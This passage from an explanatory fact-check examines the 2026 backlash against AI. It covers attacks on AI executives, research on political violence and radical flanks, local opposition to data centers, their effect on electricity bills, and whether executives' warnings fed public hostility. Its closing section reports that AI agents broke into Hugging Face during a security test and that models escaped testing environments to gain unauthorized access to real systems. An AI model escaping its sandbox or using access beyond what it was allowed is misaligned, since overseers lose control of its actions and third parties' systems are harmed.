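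The range is wide, and the method depends on the rain having no other effect on the vote. The riots were also much larger than anything connected with AI, and white voters' reactions to them had a lot to do with race, so there is little reason to expect one firebomb to swing an election.

Riots do not always backfire, either. *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), by Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands, found that local voters became more willing to fund public schools after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. This suggests that some saw the riot as a sign of a problem worth fixing.

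So Barnes's claim usually holds, but not always. It fits the one case in the article where the attacker's demand is clear. Gibson said after the shooting he still supported the data center, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026).

Intimidation could work in ways that don't show up in this evidence. A council member in another city might see the photographs of Gibson's door and vote against a data center, or decide not to run again. They would have good reason to keep quiet about why, so researchers would struggle to measure the effect.

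### Can extremists help the moderates?

A movement's radical flank is the part with more extreme aims or tactics. Some activists argue that a radical flank helps because it makes the rest of the movement look reasonable. In the AI dispute, this would mean the firebombing made PauseAI's demands easier to accept.

Experiments give this idea some support. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked 2,772 people to read about factions in the animal rights or climate movement. People supported a moderate faction more when the movement also had a faction that used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

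However, in six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg and Willer also found that extreme protest actions reduced support for the movements that used them. Even people who started out sympathetic to the cause found it harder to identify with the protesters. Extreme tactics could therefore gain a movement's moderates some support while reducing support for the cause as a whole.

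Both papers measured opinions shortly after people read a description, so they can't show whether the effects last or change any laws. The experiments on radical flanks also made it clearer than real news does which faction had done what. PauseAI had to answer for a man who had posted on its forum, and people online blamed everyone who warns about extinction. If the public can't tell the factions apart, the moderates will be blamed too and won't look more reasonable by comparison.

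In *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015), Chenoweth and Kurt Schock looked for the same effect in 106 real nonviolent campaigns, some of which took place alongside armed groups. The armed groups had no direct effect on success on average, but they tended to reduce participation, which hurt the campaigns indirectly. Lower participation is probably the bigger danger for opponents of AI, who depend on ordinary people turning up to council meetings.

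### How many Americans support political violence?

Surveys have appeared to show that between 8 and 40 percent of Americans support political violence. In *Current Research Overstates American Support for Political Violence* (2022), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and Clayton Nall argued that much of this support was not real.

They blamed vague wording and inattentive respondents. "Violence" could mean anything from a shove at a rally to a murder, so respondents who approve of the shove get counted with those who approve of the murder. Some people also click through surveys without reading them, and their random answers make rare opinions look more common than they are.

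The second problem can be large. If, for example, 2 percent of the public truly supports violence and 15 percent of survey respondents answer yes or no at random, half of those random answers will be yes, adding 7.5 points. The survey would then report support of about 9 percent, more than four times the true figure.

Westwood and colleagues ran four survey experiments with 4,904 people, describing specific acts of violence and checking whether respondents had paid attention. Their median estimate of support was 2.9 percent, compared with 18.5 percent in earlier research. Support still depends on the act and the victim, and the experiments covered violence between Democrats and Republicans, not attacks on business executives. Someone who would never excuse an attack on a neighbor over politics might feel differently about an attack on a billionaire.

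The same flaws probably affect more recent polls. In September 2025, after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, YouGov found that 11 percent of Americans thought violence could be justified to achieve political goals, while 72 percent said it never could. Some of the 11 percent may have been thinking of the American Revolution. The Emerson poll's figure of 41 percent among young voters may also be too high, although vague wording is less likely to be the reason because that question named a specific killing.

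The lower estimates are only partly reassuring, because three percent of American adults is about 8 million people. Nearly all of them will never attack anyone, but one person can carry out an attack like those in April. Public support for violence is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks will happen.

### Will violence grow with the movement?

Barnes's last claim is that unless the companies change, AI populism will keep growing, "as will the potential for violence that accompanies it". The word "potential" makes the prediction about violence hard to disprove, because the potential could grow even in a year without attacks. If the prediction means there will be more attacks, it is plausible but weakly supported.

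The main argument for it is that if one opponent of AI in ten million is willing to kill, doubling the number of opponents should double the number of potential killers. Publicity could add to the risk, because people considering violence may copy attacks they read about.

But the share of opponents who turn violent doesn't have to stay the same. A large movement usually gives people more chances to win by voting or protesting, which leaves them less reason to use force. In the American environmental movement, for example, members of the Earth Liberation Front, a loose network of radicals, burned buildings in several states in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The climate protests of 2019 involved far more people and were almost entirely peaceful.

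Attacks on people who develop technology do not need a movement behind them, either. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, worked alone. He killed three people and injured 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 because he wanted to bring down industrial society. His attacks were far deadlier than those of April 2026, though the public was much friendlier to technology during his campaign. Americans were very positive about computers in 1999, shortly after his arrest.

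The record was also very short when Barnes made the forecast. Nolan mentions a man who threatened to attack OpenAI's staff in November 2025, prompting the company to tell employees to shelter in place. The two attacks in April followed. Axios reported that opposition to data centers in the Indianapolis area had been "widespread and staunch" but had not turned violent before the shooting.

A better test would be to count attacks and serious threats every few months, using the same definition each time, and compare them with the number of protests. If attacks rose faster than protests, the movement would be getting more violent. If both rose together, Barnes's forecast would be right, but only because there were more opponents. Incidents like the gunfire of April 12 should not count unless investigators find a link to AI, or the total will rise because reporters have started looking for such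 stories.

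## Why are data centers a target, and do they raise household bills?

Data centers attract opposition partly because they need local permission, which gives residents a say they don't have over AI itself. They have raised electricity costs in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where demand for power has outrun supply. In most of the country, there is much less evidence that they have raised household bills. The 25 percent increase Barnes quotes for Virginia comes from serious research, but it applies to only part of the bill.

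### Why people object to the buildings

A data center often needs a rezoning or a special permit from elected local officials, which gives residents the kind of leverage Sun described. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* points out that people who can't get their member of Congress to do anything can still delay almost any building in their town. Americans fight many kinds of construction near their homes, so some of the opposition may have little to do with AI.

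Data centers also bring few permanent jobs. The most detailed evidence comes from *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by JLARC, the state legislature's auditors. It estimates that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. Construction employs about 1,500 people at its peak but usually takes only 12 to 18 months.

Data centers can bring a county or city a lot of tax revenue. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, they supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. But Quartz (2026) reports that the tax exemptions Virginia uses to attract them cost the state more than $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $1 million for each of the 1,610 jobs the industry added. This comparison is a little unfair, because the exemptions apply to the whole industry and not just to that year's growth.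 JLARC estimated that data centers support 74,000 jobs in Virginia, mostly through construction.

Noise is a problem for some neighbors. A third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, and some residents say the constant low-frequency sound affects their well-being. The sound is too quiet to damage hearing and rarely breaks the law. Local noise rules mostly target short, loud disturbances like parties and barking dogs, so they do little about a constant hum. Still, JLARC found that most data centers draw no noise complaints.

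Water use is a weaker objection, at least in Virginia. Most data centers there use no more water than a large office building, although a few use much more. Those few could cause more trouble in a drier state than in Virginia, which has plenty of water. Platformer says complaints about water use have often been overstated.

### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

Data Center Watch, run by the company 10a Labs, counts every data center project that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Heatmap Pro, a data service, has a stricter count that includes only projects that developers canceled after local opposition.

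The figures below come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled | 2 | 6 | 25 | More than 20 |
| Blocked or delayed | No figure | No figure | 48 ($156 billion) | 75 ($130 billion) |

The 48 projects appear to be the same ones that Axios credited to CNBC in April.

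Opponents blocked or delayed about six times as many projects in the first quarter of 2026 as in an average quarter of 2025. The average value of these projects fell from $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, so their total value rose less sharply than the number of projects.

The dollar figures make the opposition look more effective than it is. A project delayed a few months by a dispute counts the same as one that never gets built, and some developers might have dropped their plans anyway. Data Center Watch also sells detailed versions of its reports, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

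The canceled projects are also a small part of the planned expansion. According to Gizmodo, the 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power. BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035, more than 20 times as much. But investors have begun to worry. Morgan Stanley analysts quoted by Axios called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint", especially on data centers.

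The campaign is also becoming better organized. Data Center Watch (2026) counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, and more than 235,000 petition signatures collected in that quarter. The number of groups seems to depend heavily on the date and method of counting, since Fortune was still reporting 188 in May. Fortune (2026) later reported that large national organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, were also involved.

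Local votes have had mixed results. Axios reported in April that voters in one Missouri city removed half the council over a $6 billion data center, which was then blocked. In Saline, Michigan, residents voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. Opponents have mostly relied on petitions, hearings and votes, and violence such as the shooting at Ron Gibson's home has been rare.

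Some opponents want a statewide moratorium, or temporary ban, and legislators in 14 states proposed one in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month halt to new construction, but the governor vetoed it, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate*. A University of Massachusetts Lowell poll cited by Pluribus News found that 72 percent of Maine voters opposed data center construction. New York introduced a one-year pause in July. By October, moratoriums were spreading across the country, according to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

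### Polls on data centers

More Americans oppose data centers than think AI is bad for society. In the October Ipsos poll for ABC and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own community, ABC News reported. In the same poll, 42 percent said AI was good for society, so some of them must also oppose new data centers.

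The share of respondents opposed to new data centers in their area rose from 49 percent in a survey ending in March 2026 to 61 percent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed largely the same people both times. Opposition was highest among younger adults and Democrats (69 percent), but it crossed party lines.

The exact level of opposition is less certain. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that 71 percent opposed local data centers in a Gallup survey from early March, 22 points more than in Annenberg's survey from about the same time. The wording and the choice of answers may explain the gap, since Gallup asked about AI data centers and almost everyone took a side. In June, an Ipsos poll for Reuters found that 57 percent opposed local data centers. TechRadar reports that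 in an August Heatmap Pro poll, 75 percent of registered voters were opposed and only 4 percent strongly supported a local data center, down from 13 percent a year earlier.

In the Gallup survey, 71 percent opposed a data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. A general dislike of construction therefore cannot explain all of the opposition to data centers.

Pollsters disagree about how much electricity prices matter. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 77 percent of respondents worried that data centers would raise the cost of electricity, but people who worry about their bills may not oppose data centers for that reason. A Harvard poll described in Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests that many people care more about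 how a data center would affect life in their community.

### Where the Virginia figure comes from

Barnes doesn't name a source for the 25 percent figure. It probably comes from a white paper about the cost of generating electricity, not about household rates. Rinehart (2026), in *Data Centers Make Easy Targets For Rising Energy Bills*, traced the same number from a letter by three US senators to a New York Times article and then to the white paper. The claim changed along the way:

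1. In June 2025, Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers*, projected that the growth of data centers and cryptocurrency mining would raise wholesale electricity costs by 8 percent nationally and by more than 25 percent in Central and Northern Virginia. They were measuring the cost of generating power.
2. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, published a summary whose headline applied the increases to "electricity bills" and changed "more than 25%" to "as much as 25%".
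3. In December 2025, the senators wrote that bills could rise by up to 25 percent in states like Virginia.
4. In April 2026, Barnes wrote in The New Republic that residential rates could rise by that much.

Households also pay for the wires that deliver their power, so an increase in generation costs raises the whole bill by a smaller percentage. If generation makes up half of a bill, a 25 percent increase in its cost adds 12.5 percent to the total.

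JLARC's study has a similar figure that does apply to households. In 2023, a typical customer of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances). JLARC estimated that if data centers grew as fast as the industry wanted, they would add as much as $23 a month to that by 2030, or 26 percent. At half that growth, they would add about $7, or 8 percent. JLARC thought the faster growth would be very difficult to achieve and even the slower growth would be difficult.

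JLARC's figures also leave out some of the charges on the bill, including those for local poles and wires. If those charges came to $45 a month, for example, the $23 would increase the whole bill by 17 percent. So Barnes could have accurately written that data centers might add about 25 percent to the generation and transmission charges of a typical household in much of Virginia.

The researchers in both studies tried to isolate the effect of growing demand, mostly from data centers, and did not predict how much bills will rise in total. Bills can also rise because of inflation, storms or fuel prices. Dominion's projections for the whole bill, which include inflation, show much larger increases than JLARC's. A Virginia household could therefore see its bill rise by more than 25 percent even if data centers added only a few dollars.

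Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the 25 percent figure an extreme case and prefers JLARC's lower estimate. Rinehart also questions why Wade and colleagues expected old coal plants to supply so much of the extra power when utilities could build gas plants. Wade and colleagues explain that running an old coal plant costs less in the short run than building a new gas one, and that approving a new power plant takes three to five years, while a data center can connect to the grid in two years or less.

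The same research team published higher estimates in May 2026, after Barnes's article. NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026) projects that data centers and cryptocurrency mining will raise wholesale electricity prices by 6 to 29 percent nationally by 2030, and by up to 57 percent in some regions. The increase depends heavily on the price of natural gas. Spreading data centers more evenly around the country would reduce the worst regional increases but hardly change the national average.

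### How a data center changes other people's bills

A large new customer can make electricity cheaper or more expensive for everyone else, depending on how much it costs to serve that customer and who pays.

Data centers can raise the price of power. In competitive wholesale markets, the grid operator uses the cheapest power plants first, and the last plant it needs sets the price for all of them, as Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara explain in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026). Suppose the last plant charges $40 per megawatt-hour, and a data center's demand makes the operator turn to one that charges $50. Every buyer in that market then pays $50, even for power they were already using.

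A data center may also need new power plants, transmission lines and substations. In Virginia, data centers pay for the substations built to serve them, but all customers share the cost of power plants and most transmission lines. Mark Gribbin, who led the JLARC study, told Cardinal News (2024) that if a utility builds a gas plant, "everyone gets charged for a portion of it".

Utilities and state regulators decide how to divide these shared costs. They usually group customers into classes, such as households and large businesses, and try to charge each class what it costs to serve. This gets harder when demand grows quickly. JLARC gives the example of a utility that assigns 55 percent of its costs to households based on a forecast. If data centers grow faster than expected and households account for only 52 percent, households overpay until the next review, which can take two years.

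Data centers can lower household bills by spreading fixed costs over more electricity sales. A power line, for example, costs about the same to maintain at half capacity as it does near full capacity.

For example, a power system might cost $1 billion a year to run and sell 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity. A data center then adds 2 terawatt-hours of demand, and everyone pays the same average price.

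| | Total cost | Electricity sold | Average price per kWh | Monthly bill for 1,000 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10 cents | $100 |
| It adds $150 million in costs | $1,150 million | 12 TWh | 9.6 cents | $96 |
| It adds $350 million in costs | $1,350 million | 12 TWh | 11.25 cents | $112.50 |

The price stays the same if the data center adds exactly $200 million in costs, because that is what 2 terawatt-hours cost at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The other customers pay less if it adds less than that, and more if it adds more.

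In the expensive case, the data center pays $225 million at the average price, and the other customers cover the remaining $125 million of the extra cost. Regulators could instead make the data center pay the full $350 million, and everyone else would still pay 10 cents.

But the other customers would still risk higher bills if the data center closed. If $250 million of the extra cost was for new plants and lines that the utility still had to pay for, the remaining customers would owe $1,250 million for 10 terawatt-hours, or 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities can reduce this risk by requiring long contracts with minimum payments. AEP Ohio, for instance, proposed making large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the energy they expected to need, for at least 12 years, even if they used less.

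### What happened to prices before 2025

Until recently, growth in electricity demand often seems to have lowered prices. According to Rinehart, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, a 10 percent increase in a state's electricity demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. The grid often had spare capacity, so new customers helped pay for equipment that already existed.

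That is only a correlation, and low prices may be partly causing the growth in demand, since companies that use a lot of power tend to choose states where it is cheap. But JLARC's consultants looked directly at how Virginia's utilities divided their costs, and in 2024 they found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service.

Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that the average residential electricity price rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after roughly tracking inflation since 2019. They attribute the rise to several causes that vary by region, including storms, fuel prices and the replacement of old equipment. Their review received support from the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centers.

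These other causes can be large. In California, wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to the price of electricity. In Maine, repairs after the storms of 2024 cost the average customer of one utility about $20 a month. After adjusting for inflation, electricity prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025 and rose in 27. E3, the consulting firm that did JLARC's modeling, also argues in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that data centers are an easy target and that the relationship between demand and rates is complex.

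### The strongest evidence of higher bills

The clearest case of data centers raising costs is in the region run by PJM, the country's largest grid operator. PJM covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, New Jersey and Ohio. It pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest, and sets the price at auction. Utilities pass the cost to their customers.

That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It was between $325 and $334 in the next three auctions and would have been higher without temporary price caps.

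For a household that needs 2 kilowatts at peak demand, an increase from $28.92 to $325 would raise the monthly cost from about $2 to about $20 if the utility passed on the full increase. The actual effect varies by state and utility.

Data centers are responsible for much of this increase. According to BTW Media, PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion total cost of the last four main auctions. Spread evenly over four years and the region's 67 million customers, that would be about $110 per customer per year, though businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay some of it. PJM (2025) also attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in its peak demand forecast to data centers.

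About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for ones that had not been built, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel many of those projects, customers will have paid to prepare for demand that never arrived. The high prices are also partly due to the retirement of old power plants, which has reduced supply.

Outside PJM's auctions, the evidence is more local and often comes from groups with a stake in the result. Fortune (2025) reports that Indiana passed a law meant to make data centers pay most of the cost of serving them, but a consumer group says the first plan filed under it leaves other customers with nearly 40 percent of that cost. The group also found that household utility bills in Indiana rose by 17.5 percent in 2025, but that figure does not show how much of the increase data centers caused. Texas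 now requires tech companies to pay for the grid upgrades they need, and Microsoft has voluntarily promised to cover its power costs.

Barnes's April 2026 claim that data centers had already had significant effects on "local populations' electrical bills" was therefore reasonable for the PJM region but not for the whole country. Even in PJM, "local" is misleading, because customers across the region pay the higher auction costs, including people who live hundreds of miles from the nearest data center.

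A town that refuses a data center would avoid the noise, but its residents could pay higher bills anyway. JLARC warned that if Virginia slowed the growth of data centers, developers might build them in other PJM states instead, which would still raise energy prices across the region.

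## Did the executives' own warnings turn people against AI?

The warnings have probably made some people more worried about AI, especially about jobs, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for the hostility. Before the best-known warning about job losses, most Americans already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Experiments show that warnings can change people's beliefs about AI, but usually only slightly. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether a warning from an AI executive makes people dislike the industry.

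### What Altman and Amodei said

Barnes writes in The New Republic that Altman and Amodei have "oscillated" for years between a future in which AI exterminates humanity and one in which it takes people's jobs. Both have warned of both dangers, but Altman's starkest warnings were about extinction, while Amodei's best-known warning is about jobs.

In February 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT came out, he told an interviewer that the bad case would be "lights out for all of us". That May, he told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". Two weeks later, he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside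 pandemics and nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) quote the statement in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Altman has usually been more cheerful about jobs. In a September 2024 essay, he wrote that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable. But in July 2025 he told a Federal Reserve conference that some kinds of work, such as customer support, would be "totally, totally gone".

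Amodei gave his best-known warning in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In the same interview, he described a possible future where cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, but a fifth of people have no job. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the money AI companies make each time someone uses a model. Barnes leaves out the benefits and the tax, which makes the warning sound bleaker than it was.

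Barnes also simplifies the danger from biological weapons. The article describes AI itself using such a weapon to kill everyone, but when Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, he was mainly worried that AI would help more people carry out biological attacks.

Amodei was still giving warnings in 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January in which he said humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", but also criticized the exaggerated "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024. In April, he repeated his concern about a "serious employment crisis" just after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that the company let only a few partners use it. Axios reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing", so he was already publicly criticizing Amodei for much the same thing when Barnes criticized them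 both.

Amodei and Altman have both since softened their message. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei now describes AI as multiplying what workers produce, and that Altman has made a similar change, as their companies prepare to go public. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, a claim Fortune (2026) contrasted with Amodei's earlier forecasts.

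### Who gets the blame

A week after the attack on Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of what people were saying about AI was not responsible and that such ideas "do have consequences" (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). He criticized both the "doomers" and the optimists who promise everyone a beach house, and he wanted AI companies to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families. Blaming irresponsible talk is convenient for OpenAI, whose main rival is run by the executive best known for warning about jobs, but the same criticism would apply to much of what Altman said in 2023.

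Maney (2026), a business consultant, thinks the problem is hype. In *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and the other AI kingpins*, Maney argues that people accept an invention when it works reliably and they understand why they need it. In Maney's view, the public can see that a chatbot is better than a search engine, but executives were telling people that they should already have a team of AI agents doing half their work, or that they would soon be unemployed. Maney thinks this asked the public to accept too much too fast and also threatened them.

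Some critics go further and treat the warnings as sales talk for investors. Barnes says they may be perfect for funding rounds, and Angelo writes that they may help justify the companies' valuations. The suspicion is reasonable, because software that could replace half of all junior office workers would be very valuable, and Amodei gave his May 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's new models. But he was also asking for a tax on his own company. The warning could have changed public opinion whatever his motive, since a forecast meant for investors can frighten workers just as much as a sincere one.

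Amodei replied in August 2026 to a critic who had accused him of turning the public against AI. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that warnings from AI leaders were not the primary cause. He instead blamed a decades-old distrust of companies and governments, which he thought no marketing campaign could fix. In an extract on Willison (2026), he wrote that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché most people think is deceptive, and that "actually curing cancer" would work. He thought it was much fairer to criticize the companies for failing to deliver on their big promises than for their messaging. He also argued that being honest about the risks does no more damage to trust than avoiding the subject, and may do less.

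Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose gradually for two years before slipping in 2026. Altman and Amodei were giving warnings throughout those two years, so the warnings did not stop trust from growing. But distrust that goes back decades can't explain why trust rose and then fell, either.

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that many Americans doubt they will be among the winners from AI because of what technology has done over the last 20 years. The magazine concluded that the industry misunderstands the problem if it hopes to end the backlash by changing its messaging. Platformer similarly blamed AI's side effects, which it said were growing faster than the industry could address them. Futurism argued that nobody can separate AI's image from its leaders' talk of extinction,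 but it also listed harms that people can already see, such as air pollution from a data center in Memphis.

Another defense of the warnings is that companies should give them even if they make the industry less popular. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that those who make the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that workers would be a little better off for having heard it. Barnes's causal claim could still be true, since even a true warning can make people angry at the person who gives it. But if the danger is real, telling executives to stop talking about it would be bad advice. Critics can still ask why someone who believes the warning is building the technology at all, and Amodei has acknowledged that his position is strange.

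### Did concern rise after the warnings?

The timing fits the extinction warnings best, because the statement that Altman and Amodei signed came out during the jump in concern that Pew recorded between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. But ChatGPT also spread during those months, and many people tried such a tool for the first time, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

The statement does not seem to have made many people curious about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after it. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when there was heavy news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are an imperfect measure of concern, since someone can worry about a warning they heard on television without looking it up.

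Pew's survey of August 2024 shows that most people already expected AI to cause job losses before Amodei's interview. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who had not read any message about AI, 66 percent expected it to reduce employment. Amodei told Axios that most workers were "unaware that this is about to happen". He may have been right that they did not expect the losses so soon.

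That pessimism then grew by 14 points between the Quinnipiac University Poll's surveys of April 2025 and March 2026. Amodei's interview came a month after the first survey and could have contributed, but so could many other events that year, including layoffs that companies attributed to AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) connects the worsening mood to the huge sums companies were putting into AI. Even if warnings caused the whole increase, 56 percent of people were already pessimistic in April 2025.

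Pollsters seem to have asked how much people have heard about AI in general, but not whether they have heard the executives' warnings. The share of adults who have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Many of these adults may never have heard of Amodei, but they could still have learned of his forecast from a headline or a worried colleague.

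In late 2025, an Anthropic survey of 52,000 Americans found that job loss was the top fear about AI in both parties, with 64 percent worried about it overall. People mentioned criminals, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". If talk of extinction were driving the hostility, rogue AI would probably rank higher. The worry about jobs varied little by state, from 57 percent in Mississippi to 71 percent in Iowa. That suggests a nationwide cause, which could equally be news about the executives' warnings or the technology itself.

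Some workers may be judging by what they see AI do. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 American workers in six rounds. On average, workers thought they had a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. The figure was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in similar occupations. Fear was higher among those who used AI for core tasks such as programming, and lower among those who used it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from using AI how well it could replace them.

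This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because people who fear for their jobs have a reason to practice with AI. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 British adults, found that using generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and gave them a better opinion of it. Both results may be right, because people could enjoy first trying a chatbot in 2024 and still be alarmed after months of watching a better one write their code.

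### Experiments on warnings

Experiments can show more than timing can because researchers randomly choose who sees a warning. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings of extinction. Battiston and colleagues tested warnings about jobs, as did Merritt, Dominski and colleagues in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes another experiment on job warnings, by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang.

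| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK, 2024 | Five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| UC Merced | 2,440 US adults, March 2024 | Forecast of AI replacing workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Somewhat more concern about unemployment, no change in policy views |
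| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, late 2024 | Made-up political statement that AI would cost jobs | Share wanting politicians to intervene rose by 6.7 points |
| Merritt and colleagues | About 2,000 managers in the US and UK, November 2025 | Two-minute video on AI and job losses | Intention to adopt or promote AI fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations |

The extinction headlines had a small effect. An increase of 0.28 is only 7 percent of the range of a five-point scale. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of effects tested. They also found that even after reading the headlines, people considered immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, more likely than a catastrophe.

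Menon and Zhang's results fit poorly with the theory that alarming forecasts make people worry, because only the most distant forecast, for 2060, significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) suggests that participants may have found the 2060 forecast more believable than the others. Amodei's forecast of one to five years is closer to the dates that had less effect. But AI has improved greatly since March 2024, and a short-term forecast may be more believable now.

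Battiston and colleagues found clearer effects, and their experiment also tested Lehane's approach. Among participants who read an optimistic statement promising higher productivity and new jobs, the share who wanted politicians to intervene fell by 2.6 points, less than half the increase from the pessimistic statement. Positive messages can therefore help the industry a little. Among those who read a balanced statement of the benefits and dangers, which is closest to what Amodei usually says, the share still rose by 4 points, so adding good news to the warning did not cancel its effect.

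The largest effect was among the managers. About two-thirds of those who watched the video about job losses were less willing to adopt or promote AI than the average manager in the comparison group, who saw a neutral video. If the video had no effect, the share would have been half. A video about AI's productivity benefits, shown to another group, made no significant difference on average, probably because most of the managers already thought well of AI. Merritt and colleagues come closest to showing that a warning can turn people against AI, though their participants were thinking about their own teams, not the industry.

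Of the two scenarios Barnes describes, job loss seems to be the more powerful message. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers want to mobilize the public on AI risk. They had no comparison group, so they measured which messages people find persuasive, not whether anyone changed their mind.

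None of these experiments tested Barnes's claim. The warnings came from headlines, unnamed experts, a fictional politician and a summary of research. A warning from an executive could be more convincing because he knows the product, or less convincing because he sells it. The main results also concern AI's risks, policies and use, so they don't show whether the warnings made people angrier at the companies. And a single message in a survey is very different from years of news coverage. The effect of one headline might fade within days, or many headlines together might have a much larger effect than the experiments suggest.

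### The Hugging Face break-in and the September warning

Two events after Barnes's article gave people new reasons to fear AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had got out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. People who warned about losing control of AI could now point to an actual incident. Until then, the warnings had mostly been forecasts, which people could dismiss as hype or science fiction.

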